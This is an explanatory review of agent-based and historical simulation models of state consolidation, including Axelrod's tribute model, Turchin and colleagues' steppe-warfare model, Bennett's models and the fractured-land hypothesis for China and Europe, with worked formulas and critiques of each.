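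Over 1,000 periods, the distance at which a capital can still extract half of the possible revenue grows from 3 cells to 10. In the sample run, conquest first produced hierarchies of up to eleven layers. The capitals then removed the intermediaries, and by period 1,000 every state was flat. All 30 runs followed a similar course. Indirect rule peaked shortly after period 100 and then declined. After period 1,000, it returned only briefly following a conquest.

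Cederman and Girardin conclude that technological change is enough to bring about direct rule, but this result depends on two assumptions. The first is a sharp drop with distance. When they replaced it with a smooth percentage decline, indirect rule never covered more than a quarter of the map. The second is that capitals can dismiss a lord without a civil war, which is generous because the real process involved long struggles over taxes and private armies. Cederman and Girardin call the empirical question wide open.

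OrgForms also shows a weakness in measuring consolidation by counting states. A kingdom whose lords keep their own revenue and a centralized state of the same area each count as one, although power is much more dispersed in the kingdom. When central rulers sideline their lords, power becomes more concentrated even if the number of states and their borders stay the same.

States can also change their political regime. Cederman and Gleditsch (2004), in *Conquest and Regime Change*, modelled how democracy could spread from a few states to about half of them. Conquest eliminates some states, and the survivors may change regime according to their surroundings. The chance that a state becomes democratic rises along an S-shaped curve with the share of democracies among its neighbours, and a similar rule governs the return to autocracy. Cederman and Gleditsch fitted the rule for democratization to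 historical data, so the influence of neighbours is an assumption of the model. The simulated spread of democracy resembled the historical one only when states could change regime and democracies also had collective security.

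## Can large powers form by extortion rather than conquest?

The capitals in Cederman's models grow by annexing provinces, but a ruler can also leave a neighbour in place and make it pay tribute. Tilly gave extortion a central role in the making of states, and Robert Axelrod's *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (1995) simulates it. In his *tribute model*, one actor demands part of another's wealth under threat of war but takes no land.

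Consolidation here means that one actor comes to hold most of the wealth, or that several actors begin to behave as one. Every run begins and ends with ten actors, so there can't be a single survivor. There is no absorbing state either, because an actor that has lost everything still gets a small income the next year.

### Pay or fight

The ten actors sit on a circle, so each has two neighbours. Each starts with a random amount of wealth between 300 and 500 units. Each year the program picks three actors, one after another, and each may demand tribute. The target can pay 250 units, or everything it has if that is less. If it refuses, the two fight, and each loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other's wealth. A harvest then adds 20 units to every actor's wealth. A typical run lasts 1,000 years.

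An actor chooses the target with the highest value of

(W_A − W_T) / W_A × possible payment

where W_A is its own wealth and W_T the target's. The fraction measures how vulnerable the target is. If no target is weaker than the actor, it makes no demand.

The 1995 text defines the possible payment as the "maximum" of the target's wealth and 250. That must be a slip, because a target with no wealth would then count as able to pay 250. Axelrod's 1997 book *The Complexity of Cooperation* has "the lesser of" instead, and his program, *Tribute40.p* on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, also uses the smaller figure.

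The target fights only if fighting costs less than paying. For a target without allies, fighting costs a quarter of the demander's wealth, up to everything the target has. It therefore pays when

¼ W_A ≥ the smaller of 250 and W_T

A target with at least 250 units of wealth pays only if the demander has at least 1,000, and a poorer target pays only if the demander has at least four times its wealth. No actor starts near either threshold, so the first demand of every run ends in a fight.

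In Axelrod's example, an actor with 500 units threatens to fight a neighbour that has 400 unless it pays 250. The neighbour would lose only 125 by fighting, so it fights. The demander loses 100, leaving it with 400 and the neighbour with 275. The demander would have been better off making no demand, but its rule depends only on whether the target is weaker, not on whether the target will pay.

Each fight destroys a quarter of the two sides' combined wealth and widens the gap between them by a quarter. If this pair kept fighting with no harvests in between, the weaker side would give in after the fourth fight, when it had about 20 units left and the demander had 264. The demander would have lost 236 units to collect 20. Extortion becomes lucrative only when the demander has more than 1,000 units, because any neighbour without allies then gives up as much as 250 without a fight. An actor that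 starts with 500 units and neither fights nor pays tribute reaches 1,000 after 25 harvests.

### How victims become allies

Payments and fights also determine whom an actor will help, because they change actors' *commitments* to one another. Commitments run from 0 to 100% and all start at zero. A payment raises the payer's and receiver's commitments to each other by 10 percentage points. Axelrod reasons that the payer falls partly under the receiver's control, while the receiver wants to protect a source of income. Fighting on the same side also raises commitments by 10 points, and fighting on opposite sides lowers them by 10.

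When two actors fight, others join the side they are more committed to, or stay out if their commitments are equal. An actor with 1,000 units and a 20% commitment to a side contributes 200. Allies must also form an unbroken chain on the map, so actor 5 can threaten actor 8 only if actors 6 and 7 both join its side.

In the first run, for example, actor 5 demanded payment from actor 4 in year 9. Actor 4 fought and suffered more damage than it inflicted. When actor 5 repeated the demand in year 10, actor 4 paid. The next year, actor 4's support allowed actor 5 to reach actor 3, which also paid. By year 14, actors 3 and 4 were fighting alongside actor 5 against actor 2.

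Allies also change the payment threshold. In the program, defenders share the damage in proportion to the forces they contribute. Suppose a demander with 1,000 units threatens a target with 500. Alone, the target would lose 250 whether it paid or fought, and it pays. If a neighbour with 1,000 units has a 20% commitment to the target, it adds 200 units to the defence. The target then supplies 500 of the 700 units and would lose only 179 by fighting, so it fights. The neighbour loses the 71 that the target saves, but the target ignores that loss when it decides.

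Small ties like these grow into *clusters*, which Axelrod defines as sets of actors whose commitments to one another are all at least 50%. In year 25 of the second run, actors had only weak ties, mostly to their neighbours. In year 35, actors 3 and 4 fought 5, 6 and 7, which strengthened ties within each side and eliminated any between the two sides. By year 45 all ten actors were taking part in the same wars, and by year 50 the world had split into two clusters with no commitments between them. In many other cases, one or two actors belonged to both clusters.

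The strongest member of a cluster collects tribute from the others, and its targeting rule makes it rotate among them, although nobody planned this. To an actor with 2,000 units, a lone target with 250 is worth 219 on the formula above, while one with 1,000 is worth only 125, because it pays no more and is less vulnerable. A member that has just paid its last 250 is worth nothing and needs 13 harvests to become an ideal target again. But a member that goes untargeted for long enough becomes less attractive as it grows, and can start collecting tribute itself. Actor 5 did this in the third run, despite the presence of the stronger actor 7.

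### Five histories

Axelrod ran the model five times with the same settings and got very different results. The first run had three wealthy actors for most of its 1,000 years and a collapse near the end. The second had four wealthy actors, with no fights after year 200 and steadily growing wealth. The third had two, with intermittent wars and several moderate declines. The fourth and fifth runs produced other combinations.

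Across the five runs, 14 of the 50 actors finished with more than 10,000 units, which Axelrod counts as success. Seven started with above-average wealth and seven with below-average. He concludes that early wealth gives no lasting advantage, because rich actors are attractive targets and tend to provoke fights they would do better to avoid.

However, fourteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate advantage. The threshold for success is also low, because an actor that never paid, collected or fought would gain 20,000 units from harvests alone. A "successful" actor might therefore have ended up with half of what it would have had in isolation.

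### Dragged into other actors' wars

The collapse in the first run began in year 911, when actor 10 threatened actor 9. Actor 5, the richest actor, had only a 10% commitment to actor 9 and none to actor 10, so it joined the defence with a tenth of its forces and suffered little. All ten actors took part, with actors 5 to 9 on one side and the rest on the other. Later that year actor 9 attacked actor 10, and actor 5 contributed 20% of its forces.

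Five more wars followed between 915 and 918, with the same actors on each side. Each war made the allies more committed to one another, so the next drew in larger forces and did more damage. Seven wars on the same side would have raised actor 5's commitment to actor 9 from 10% to 80%. The richest actors on both sides lost most of their wealth, and the fighting destroyed more than three-quarters of the wealth in the world.

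One would expect a loss on that scale under these rules. Since a fight destroys a quarter of the wealth committed to it, five wars in which everyone committed everything would destroy 76% of all wealth. Recovery is slow because the ten harvests together add only 200 units a year. In a world with 100,000 units, a single war of that kind would destroy the equivalent of 125 years of harvests.

Axelrod compares this with what the historian Paul Kennedy called *imperial overstretch*, the tendency of great powers such as the Habsburgs and Britain to take on more commitments than their resources can support. In the model, a weak actor decides for itself whether to make or resist a demand, and its protector bears part of the cost. Actor 5 grew rich from tribute, but receiving it also drew actor 5 into the payers' conflicts.

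### What happens when distance disappears

Axelrod also changed the rules one at a time. The change most relevant to consolidation lets every actor reach every other, as a naval power might. A single powerful actor then tends to dominate, and commitments among actors become relatively dense.

A likely reason is the amount of tribute within an actor's reach. On the circle, an actor without allies can threaten only its two neighbours, whose harvests total 40 units a year, so over the long run it cannot take more than that. If it can reach all nine others, their harvests total 180. Each actor gets a turn about three years in ten, so one that collects 250 at every turn averages 75 a year, almost four times its own harvest. An actor on the circle can extend its reach through followers, but it has to win them first, which gives a rival on the far side time to do the same.

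Axelrod presumed that a two-dimensional map would fall somewhere in between. He didn't test this, although most models of conquest use such maps. He also gives no figures for how often one actor dominated when distance was removed, or by how much.

Other variants suggest what drives the wars and the clusters:

- Runs of up to 10,000 years never settled down. Large wars recurred, and strong actors kept rising and falling.
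- An actor that neither gave nor received commitments did very poorly. If only one actor could form them, it did very well.
- If two neighbours started with a 10% commitment to each other and everyone else with none, the pair became completely committed and usually prospered.
- When actors ignored wealth in choosing targets and always fought, two clusters still formed, and one of them ended up with virtually all the wealth.

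Another variant undermines the model's account of war by showing that its turbulent histories depend on actors ignoring information they already have. Axelrod let an actor hold back a demand when the target would lose less by fighting than by paying. An actor with this rule did much better than the rest, and an actor with the old rule did worse when everyone else had the new one. If all ten actors used the new rule, there would be no wars, since each knows everyone's wealth and commitments and can predict the target's answer. Overstretch would also disappear. A head start might then matter more, because an actor that begins with 500 units reaches 1,000 ten years before one that begins with 300.

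### Is a cluster a new state?

Axelrod wanted to know whether a cluster had become a political actor in its own right, as the thirteen American colonies did when they formed the United States. He set three criteria, based largely on how international law treats new states: effective control over subordinates, collective action, and recognition by others.

On control, he found no fights within a cluster against its strongest member. Weaker members sometimes fought each other, and the strongest stayed out if it was equally committed to both. He points out that the rules allow rebellion, since several members could combine against the strongest. The rules make this unlikely, however, because no actor makes a demand when the target's side is stronger, and once the strongest member has 1,000 units, a member without allies never saves anything by refusing to pay. Independent foreign policy was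 rare and consisted of clients drawing their protector into war.

The clusters also met the other two criteria, joint action and recognition by outsiders, but largely because of how the model is built. Strong members protected weak ones, and members attacked and defended together. Axelrod defines a cluster by high commitment, which in this model means a readiness to join someone's fights, so joint action is close to part of the definition. Outsiders took a cluster's combined strength into account, but the rules have every actor do this for every alliance.

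The more impressive result is that scattered quarrels produce stable blocs, though the rules don't require them to. This result concerns blocs formed under threat, so it is weak evidence about mergers that both sides choose, as AI systems might.

Five runs are enough for what Axelrod calls an existence proof, which shows that simple rules can produce such blocs. But they reveal very little about how often something happens. One collapse in five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The obstacle to doing more runs was the analysis, which took days or weeks. A run took only 23 seconds on a Macintosh of the day, so a thousand would have taken less than seven hours. Axelrod also admits in *The Complexity of Cooperation* that he needed a number of specific assumptions to get new actors to emerge, and he does not claim that the model is realistic or very general.

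The program is public, so other researchers can do more runs. *Tribute README* (Axelrod, 1996) explains that users set the parameters by editing the constants at the top of the program. The posted version is set up for a different experiment, with 100-year runs and a 10% tie between actors 3 and 5 from the start, so anyone repeating the original study has to change these settings first.

### Real alliances as a starting point

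Walbert, Caton and Norgaard (2018), in *Countries as Agents in a Global-Scale Computational Model*, replaced the circle with real countries and their defence agreements. They started runs from the alliances of 1945, 1960, 1980 and 2007, and used steel production to represent wealth. The help a country promises an ally depends on how long their agreement has lasted, and stays fixed during a run. Tribute is a percentage of the target's wealth. In their main experiments, the researchers varied this percentage from 10% to 100% and ran each combination of settings 100 times.

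One dominant country usually emerged, though many runs ended with the United States and Russia as opposing powers. The pattern of alliances made a large difference. In the runs from 1945, no alliance could match the United States, and it expanded. In those from 1980, the Soviet Union was the largest steel producer, but the United States and Japan together produced more and could defeat it. Higher tribute rates generally led to more war and less wealth, because countries had more reason to resist.

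Unlike Axelrod's model, this one usually settled down after an initial period of wars. Walbert and his colleagues think the fixed alliances are probably the reason, which fits what happened to actor 5, whose growing commitments ruined it. But they also changed another rule that would reduce fighting. Once a country has paid tribute to another, neither can threaten the other again, so every payment removes one possible conflict.

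## Can the spread of military technology explain where great empires arose?

Axelrod's actors are arranged on a circle and most of Cederman's states on a featureless grid, so the locations of their simulated empires can't be compared with those of real ones. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) used a map of Africa and Eurasia. They simulated the period from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE and compared where large states appeared in the model with the historical record.

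Turchin and colleagues base their explanation on *ultrasocial* institutions, which allow huge numbers of strangers to cooperate. An honest tax service, for example, benefits the whole kingdom, but local officials have a reason to let it decay because it deprives them of bribes. The researchers argue that such institutions survive mainly where war is intense, because neighbours conquer the societies that lose them. They trace the most intense warfare to horse-based military technology, which spread into the farmland around the steppe, the belt of grassland across central Eurasia.

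### From victory to institutions

Turchin and colleagues divided the map into cells that they took to be 100 km on a side. Each cell is desert, steppe or farmland and has an average elevation. Only farmland can belong to a state, and more of it becomes available over time, as it did historically. At the start, every farming cell is an independent state, and those beside the steppe have a set of military technologies that gradually spread to the rest.

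Time advances in steps of two years, and in each step cells attack randomly chosen neighbours that belong to other states. A cell fights with the strength of its whole state, which in simplified form is

power = 1 + size × average number of institutions per cell

where size is the number of cells. If A is the attacker's power and D the defender's, including any bonus for high ground, then

chance of success = (A − D) / (A + D)

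and the attack always fails if A is no larger than D.

In an illustrative attack, the attacker has ten cells with an average of four institutions each, so its power is 41. The defender has five cells with an average of two, so its power is 11. The chance of success is 30/52, or about 0.58. If the target lies in hills that add 8 to the defender's power, the chance falls to 22/60, or about 0.37. The more common contest function with an exponent of 1 would give 0.79 and 0.68, so this rule favors defenders by comparison. A successful attacker takes only the cell it attacked.

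Military technology appears in neither formula, which means that it doesn't help a state win. It matters afterwards, because it raises the chance that the victor's institutions replace those of the conquered cell. Turchin and colleagues call this replacement *ethnocide*. In simplified form,

chance of copying = lowest + (highest − lowest) × attacker's share of the military technologies

An attacker with none of the military technologies might, for example, have a 10% chance of imposing its institutions on a cell it conquers, while an attacker with all of them has a 90% chance. A big state with poor institutions can beat a small one with good institutions, so copying sometimes destroys good institutions. On average, though, winners have more institutions than losers, so copying spreads them.

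A simplified calculation shows why copying matters so much. Suppose that in each step a cell without a given institution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing it, and a cell that has it has a 1 in 500 chance of losing it. Without war, about 5% of cells will have the institution in the long run. Now let conquest spread it too, at a rate s. The share of cells with the institution, x, settles where gains equal losses:

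0.0001(1 − x) + s × x(1 − x) = 0.002x

About 8% of cells have the institution when s is 0.001, compared with about 80% when s is 0.01. Conquest has to spread an institution faster than it decays, and the lower rate is too slow for that.

States can also break up into their individual cells:

chance of breaking up = base + a × size − b × average number of institutions

Institutions therefore help a state both win wars and stay together. A state of 60 cells with an average of four institutions has a 25% chance of breaking up in each step if the base is 5%, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1. With an average of six institutions, the chance falls to 5%.

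Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the model independently in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* and report that every state has at least a 5% chance of disintegrating in each step. At that rate, half of all states would break up within about 27 years and only 8% would last a century, even if no neighbour took any of their land.

### How well the map fits

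Turchin and colleagues compared simulated and historical *imperial density*, which is how often a cell belonged to a large state. In the historical data a large state is one that held at least ten cells for at least a century. They divided the 3,000 years into three eras. With 2,647 cells in each, they had 7,941 points to compare, and the full model explained 65% of the variance. They then removed parts of it:

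| Version | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Without elevation | 48% |
| Military technology seeded at random | 17% |
| Military technology has no effect on copying | 16% |

The random seeding test is the most informative of these because it keeps the same coasts, mountains and farmland and changes only where the technology starts. Most of the fit disappears, so the shape of the map alone can't produce the result in this model.

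The 65% figure needs some care because Turchin and colleagues chose the model's parameters partly by searching for values that fitted the historical data. They also measured the fit with a linear regression, which tests whether the pattern matches regardless of scale, so a simulation that put large states in the right places half as often as history did could still score 100%. The 7,941 points also represent far fewer independent cases, because neighbouring cells usually belonged to the same empires. Turchin and colleagues checked for this last problem and found that horse warfare and distance from the steppe remained the best predictors.

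Madge and colleagues confirmed that the published rules produce the published map, a useful check on a model with so many parameters. They averaged 20 runs and got a slightly better fit than the original. Their last column shows the results when they changed how states choose their targets.

| Era | Original model | Independent version | Attackers prefer weak neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 56% | 66% | 22% |
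| 500 BCE–500 CE | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| 500–1500 CE | 48% | 49% | 26% |

In this *greedy* version, the chance of attacking a neighbour is proportional to one divided by its power. Given two neighbours with powers of 11 and 41, a state attacks the weaker one 79% of the time, compared with half the time in the original. Large states then spread quickly to all available land, including parts of sub-Saharan Africa where few are recorded. When Madge and colleagues scattered the technology at random in the greedy version, the results hardly changed, so the steppe no longer mattered.

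Attacks on weak neighbours usually succeed, so states that choose such targets can grow large without the help of military technology. The steppe therefore explains the location of empires only if the simulated rulers choose their targets poorly. This is a problem for the hypothesis because real rulers did not pick their victims at random, and the states in EARTH and in Johnson and colleagues' model look for an enemy they can beat.

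Madge and colleagues also compared the model with data that Turchin and colleagues had not used. Imperial density accumulated over time matched the historical distribution of city populations fairly well, with an R² that rose to 0.75 by the fifteenth century. The locations of simulated attacks matched those of historical battles poorly, because areas without large states had the most simulated attacks. Restricting the comparison to Europe, the Middle East and North Africa improved the match, but R² mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.4. The battle data came from Wikipedia, which probably covers Western wars better than others.

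Individual runs did not resemble history. Within the territory of the Roman Empire, most simulated states in 100 CE and 300 CE consisted of one or a few cells, and Madge and colleagues gave up trying to match the shapes of particular empires. The realistic map appears only after averaging over centuries and many runs.

### What exactly is an ultrasocial trait?

Thomas (2013), a researcher in computational social science, made a more basic objection in a letter to the journal. He argued that the model's central features were too simple and abstract to justify their labels, and that "ultrasocial traits" could equally be any resource, knowledge or capability that gives a region power. Turchin defended the model on his blog, quoting the published reply that these traits benefit the collective but have significant disadvantages at lower levels of society.

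That is a real difference in theory, but the program represents the cost only by making states lose institutions more easily than they gain them. It doesn't include officials who want bribes or villages that refuse to pay for a distant army. The same map would result from anything that adds to a state's power, holds it together, decays easily and spreads by conquest, which might include skilled metalworkers. The model therefore supports the claim that something of this kind spread from the steppe frontier more strongly than it supports the claim that it was cooperation.

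Thomas also seems to have thought that the centres of early civilization had a head start. Turchin answered that Egypt, Mesopotamia and northern China began with the same low level of institutions as everywhere else and emerged from the interaction of geography and war. He is right that this makes the result more impressive. The exchange settled little else. In *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* (2014), Thomas complained that the reply had missed his objections, and he partly blamed the journal's 500-word limit.

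The dates are another weak point. The model starts spreading military technology from the whole steppe in 1500 BCE. *Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare* (Turchin and two co-authors, 2016) found abundant evidence of riding on the western steppe only from the ninth century BCE, including many of the about 600 bronze bits recovered there. War chariots are older than cavalry, so 1500 BCE is not absurd for horse-based warfare in general. But because the model starts its main cause across the whole steppe at once, it can't explain why the largest empires appeared when they did, and its simulated states did not grow suddenly, as real ones did after 600 BCE.

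### Too many warriors

James Bennett, whose 2022 model covers the same territory, first set out a different mechanism in *Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (2016). The 2016 model has no ultrasocial traits. Its states consist of farmers and a smaller class of warriors, whom the farmers feed, and the balance between population and land determines whether a state grows or falls apart.

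A state gathers its warriors at a central depot and divides them equally among its border regions. Supplying them takes more people the further they go. If each supply officer can support s fighting soldiers for 100 km, the share of the force still available to fight after d steps of 100 km is

1 / (1 + 1/s)ᵈ

A state annexes a region if it can bring at least 20% more warriors there than the defender can. Unlike in the 2013 model, the outcome of a battle is not random, though chance still affects which targets states choose and how they break up.

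A state's warrior class keeps growing after the state runs out of land to conquer. Once the warriors in any region reach 90% of the number that region can support, they revolt and the state usually splits into two rival factions. Bennett takes this from *demographic-structural theory*, which attributes political breakdown to population growth that leaves too many people, especially elites, competing for too few positions. The split also helps states spread, because each faction has its own depot nearer the old border and can reach land that was too remote for the undivided state.

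This model explained 60% of the variance, or 66% when Bennett added an early state in the Indus valley. The 2013 model, which relied on an entirely different cause, did about as well. Bennett points out serious regional errors that are not visible in the total. Simulated states filled the farmland of East Asia nearly a thousand years early and expanded too late around the Mediterranean, and these errors roughly cancelled out. Neither Rome nor Persia appeared, and in the basic version India's conquerors came from the wrong direction.

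### The steppe returns

Bennett's 2022 model therefore includes the steppe, but as a threat rather than a source of institutions. Nomads near the Black and Caspian seas invent horse cavalry in 1000 BCE, and cavalry spreads across the whole steppe in about 500 years. The nomads extort goods from any state with enough territory within 200 km of them. When the states within a tribe's reach have more than about six million people, tribes form a confederation that can strike up to 550 km away. A state under pressure improves its military logistics, its neighbours then have to catch up, and the improvement spreads well beyond the nomads' reach.

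States begin with s at 1.1, so by the formula above about 4% of a force can fight 500 km from the depot. If supply improves until s reaches 2.1, the highest value for the confederations they have to match, the share more than triples to 14%.

| | Turchin and colleagues, 2013 | Bennett, 2016 | Bennett, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes large states possible | Institutions that spread through war | Growing numbers of warriors | The same, plus better logistics in response to nomads |
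| Why they break up | They outgrow their institutions | They have too many warriors for their land | The same |
| Where states begin | In every farming cell | In Egypt, Anatolia and northern China | In the Nile valley, the Fertile Crescent and northern China |
| Variance explained | 65% | 60% | 73% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Turchin and colleagues matched three eras separately, while Bennett's figures cover the whole 3,000 years at once, so a state that appears in the right place at the wrong time can still count as a match. His 2022 figure also includes nomadic confederations. All three percentages come from comparisons with essentially the same map of historical empires, which Turchin and colleagues compiled. Bennett corrected minor errors in the map and found that its cells cover about 25,000 km² at the equator, not the 10,000 that Turchin's team had thought, though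 he says this doesn't affect their results.

Unlike the other models, the 2022 model reproduces the historical growth of the largest states, which quadrupled in size within 200 years around 600 BCE. But it requires more historical information. Bennett supplies the first states, where and when cavalry was invented, the opening of new farmland, and the introduction of efficient sea and desert transport. If he delays the use of camels by 300 years, states expand into Europe and India too slowly. The 2013 model requires less of this information and still places the early centres in roughly the right locations.

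Bennett's alternative histories are more informative than his overall score. In runs without a nomadic threat, very large states never form. If nomads near East Asia invent cavalry instead, a giant state arises there around 400 BCE, some 200 years sooner than in the standard runs, but none arises in southwest Asia. By the time the nomadic threat reaches southwest Asia, small states have already filled the region, so none can gain an advantage by expanding into empty land. The effect of military technology therefore depends on how crowded a region is when the technology arrives.

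### Later tests on historical data

Other evidence comes from Seshat, a databank that codes features of past societies so that researchers can compare them statistically. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used it to test 17 possible causes of social complexity, in more than 100,000 combinations. They measured complexity by population, social hierarchy and specialized government, according to Big Think. The best-supported combination was rising agricultural productivity and new military technologies, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

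That agrees with the 2013 model on the importance of cavalry but gives farming a larger role. It doesn't show that conquest spread the institutions. *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and Hamilton, 2026) also gives farming a larger role. In its model, intensive agriculture makes populations denser, so people interact more often, which increases the need for institutions.

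In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), another Seshat study, world population, connections between regions, ironworking and horse riding all predicted changes in military technology over almost 10,000 years. The size, population and sophistication of individual states played no major role. This makes it less likely that the causation runs the other way, with large states developing better weapons because they can afford them.

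*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* supports a different part of the model. Societies have often shrunk because they failed to develop the institutions needed to govern a larger area, although societies have become more complex more often than they have become simpler. Both patterns are compatible with institutions that decay easily, as long as a pressure such as war keeps restoring them.

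These tests are less independent than they look, since Turchin took part in most of them and Seshat supplied much of the data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* describes a Seshat study that *Nature* published in 2019 and retracted in 2021. The study concluded that complex societies came before gods who punish immorality, but critics found that most of the relevant data were missing and that the researchers had recorded the gaps as evidence of absence. The result reversed when the critics used only the observed data. The same review notes that in 2026 Feinman, Galor and Kradin, writing from archaeology, economics and the theory of state origins, disputed the Seshat group's conclusions about social complexity.

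### One empire or many

An imperial density map records how often each cell belonged to a large state, but not which state, so even a perfect map would not show whether a region was consolidating. The same 300 cells produce the same map whether they belong to one empire or to three rival empires of 100 cells each. The 2013 model can therefore explain where large states appear (though geography may be a rival explanation), but not whether one of them will eventually absorb the others.

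The model's rules also make a lasting universal empire impossible. An empire's chance of breaking up keeps rising with its size, but each cell can have only a limited number of institutions to offset this risk. With the illustrative values used earlier, an empire of all 2,647 cells would be certain to dissolve in the next step. This result follows directly from the rule for breaking up, so it is not a discovery about empires.

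Bennett's 2022 model limits empires less directly. About 30% of its states end in internal crisis, and rivals annex the rest. Larger states have fewer rivals that can conquer them, so they are more likely to survive until their own elites break them up. All the largest empires end this way. When Bennett let warriors in his earlier model fill all the available places without revolting, the first states never collapsed, but large states also failed to spread across the map.

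One of his experiments does concern the balance among the surviving states. He removed the nomads and let military logistics improve at a rate that depended on the total population of the Old World, with every state receiving each improvement. The average state became stronger, and fairly large states eventually filled Eurasia. But none of them became dominant, because their neighbours had improved just as much.

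## Why does the same model unite China and leave Europe divided?

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) and a later article, Jared Diamond attributed Europe's political divisions to its broken terrain. High mountains, dense forests and an indented coast split the continent into peninsulas, islands and basins, each able to support its own state. China had a smoother coast, no large island close enough to shelter a rival, and two long navigable rivers through its heartland.

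The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe. Mountains cover over 37% of modern China and little more than 10% of Europe. Even in China proper, the farming region south of the Great Wall and east of the Tibetan plateau, more than 33% of the land lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% in Europe.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to test Diamond's claim. Turchin and colleagues had used the spread of military technology from the steppe to explain where large states arose, but their map left open whether a region would end up with one state or several. The newer model addresses that question.

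### Fighting over one cell at a time

The model divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk. The main results come from the 28,822 cells of Eurasia, which here includes North Africa. China has 1,415 of them and western Europe 1,285, so the two regions are nearly the same size. Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE.

A cell's productivity depends on how many calories it could yield from the cereals available before Columbus. Cells with a lot of river-deposited soil, which early farmers could work with simple tools, begin closer to their full yield. The others catch up by 1500 CE.

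The model runs in five-year steps. In each step, the chance of a conflict in a cell is its productivity divided by that of the most productive cell in the data. The opponent is one of the cell's six neighbours, picked with probability proportional to productivity. If the neighbours' productivities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the most productive is the opponent 40% of the time. Nothing changes if both cells belong to the same state. Otherwise the two states go to war, and the winner annexes the cell that the loser was fighting from.

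A state fights with the combined productivity of all its cells. If A and B are the two states' totals, the contest function is

chance that A wins = A / (A + B) × 1 / (1 + terrain penalty)

The penalty combines ruggedness, heat and cold, and its value comes from whichever of the two cells is harder to fight over. Suppose A has a total of 30, B has 10 and the penalty is 0.5. A's chance of winning is 0.75/1.5, or 0.50, and B's is 0.25/1.5, or 0.17. The remaining 0.33 is the chance that no land changes hands. With a penalty of 2, these chances become 0.25, 0.08 and 0.67.

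A is three times as likely to win as B in both cases. High ground helped the defender in the 2013 model, but in this model rough terrain hinders both sides equally and makes the border less likely to move.

In the model, a state fighting several wars at once divides its resources in proportion to its enemies' strength. If a state with 30 units of resources fights neighbours with 10 and 20 in the same step, it sends 10 against the first and 20 against the second, and has only even odds on each front. This rule puts a centrally located state with strong neighbours at a disadvantage.

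Coastal cells can fight across up to about 330 km of water, but these conflicts are only a tenth as likely as conflicts on land. If three of a cell's six sides face the sea, half of its potential conflicts are on land and another 5% are across water, so 45% never happen. A state can also use only a third of its overseas resources in a war. Both rules slow consolidation along an indented coast.

Finally, border cells can secede:

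chance of secession = 0.00001 × terrain penalty × number of border cells in the state

In a state with 100 border cells, a cell with a penalty of 2 has a 0.2% chance of leaving in each step. A longer border has more cells that can leave, and each is more likely to do so, so doubling the border roughly quadruples the losses. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculate that a state covering western Europe would lose about 90 cells every 250 years, while one covering China would lose about 22. They chose a low secession rate so that this difference would not be the main cause of Europe's division.

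The terrain penalty is based on a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, which implies that defending difficult ground roughly doubles an army's combat power. A cell at the 90th percentile of ruggedness has a penalty of 2, which means that two-thirds of wars there end without a conquest. The penalties for heat and cold use the same scale. The one-tenth figure for sea conflicts comes from the share of sea battles among the historical battles listed on Wikipedia.

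### Thirty histories

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the model 30 times, for 500 steps each. They measured each region's consolidation with the Herfindahl index, which is one divided by the effective number of powers.

China's average index passes 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around 500 CE, and approaches 1 by 1500, when one state holds almost everything. Europe's is only about 0.2 at the end, the same as it would be with five equal states.

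This pattern reportedly held in all 30 runs. That is strong evidence, although exceptions could still occur in up to about 10% of runs. The published error bands come from resampling the same 30 runs 10,000 times, which adds no new runs. They show the uncertainty about the average, so they are narrower than the range of possible outcomes.

The states in this model cannot form alliances, plan a series of conquests or decide to oppose the strongest power. Europe still remains divided, so many powers can survive for 2,500 simulated years without any balancing. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect alliances would strengthen the result. Europe's middle-sized states could combine against a leader, while the small states around a dominant northern China would have little choice but to join it. They left alliances out because including them would have made the simulations unmanageable, so this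 effect remains a conjecture.

### What happens without the mountains?

To find out which part of the geography was responsible, they removed the obstacles, the differences in productivity, and then both:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline | China unites and Europe stays divided |
| Equal productivity everywhere | Almost the same as the baseline |
| No terrain, climate or sea obstacles | China unites first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
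| Equal productivity and no obstacles | The two regions unite at a similar pace |

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that topography is sufficient but not necessary to explain the difference. Obstacles alone reproduce the baseline result, but China still unites first without them because its areas of productive land are more compact.

However, differences in productivity only delay Europe's unification. Without obstacles, an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquers the west. In these four versions of the model, lasting division appears only when there are obstacles.

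Cells also never secede in the version without obstacles, because the chance of secession is proportional to the terrain penalty, which this version sets to zero. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of easier conquest from that of more secure possession.

Still, the result resembles Axelrod's finding that a single power tended to dominate when every actor could reach every other. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues made a smaller change, because their states can still fight only neighbours or opponents across a limited stretch of water.

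### From "necessary and sufficient" to "sufficient but not necessary"

*Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation*, a July 2020 draft by Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, seems to make a stronger claim than the later version. It called a broad version of the hypothesis, covering both topography and the location of productive land, "necessary and sufficient, within our model". It already described topography *alone* as sufficient but not necessary.

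The two statements are compatible because if either obstacles or productivity can make China unite first, neither is necessary on its own, but at least one must be present. The published abstract no longer includes the phrase about the broad version, but the article still reports that the gap closes only when both are removed.

The model itself changed more than the conclusion did:

| | July 2020 draft | Published article |
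|---|---|---|
| Cells in the main simulation | 20,637 | 28,822 |
| Runs | 19 | 30 |
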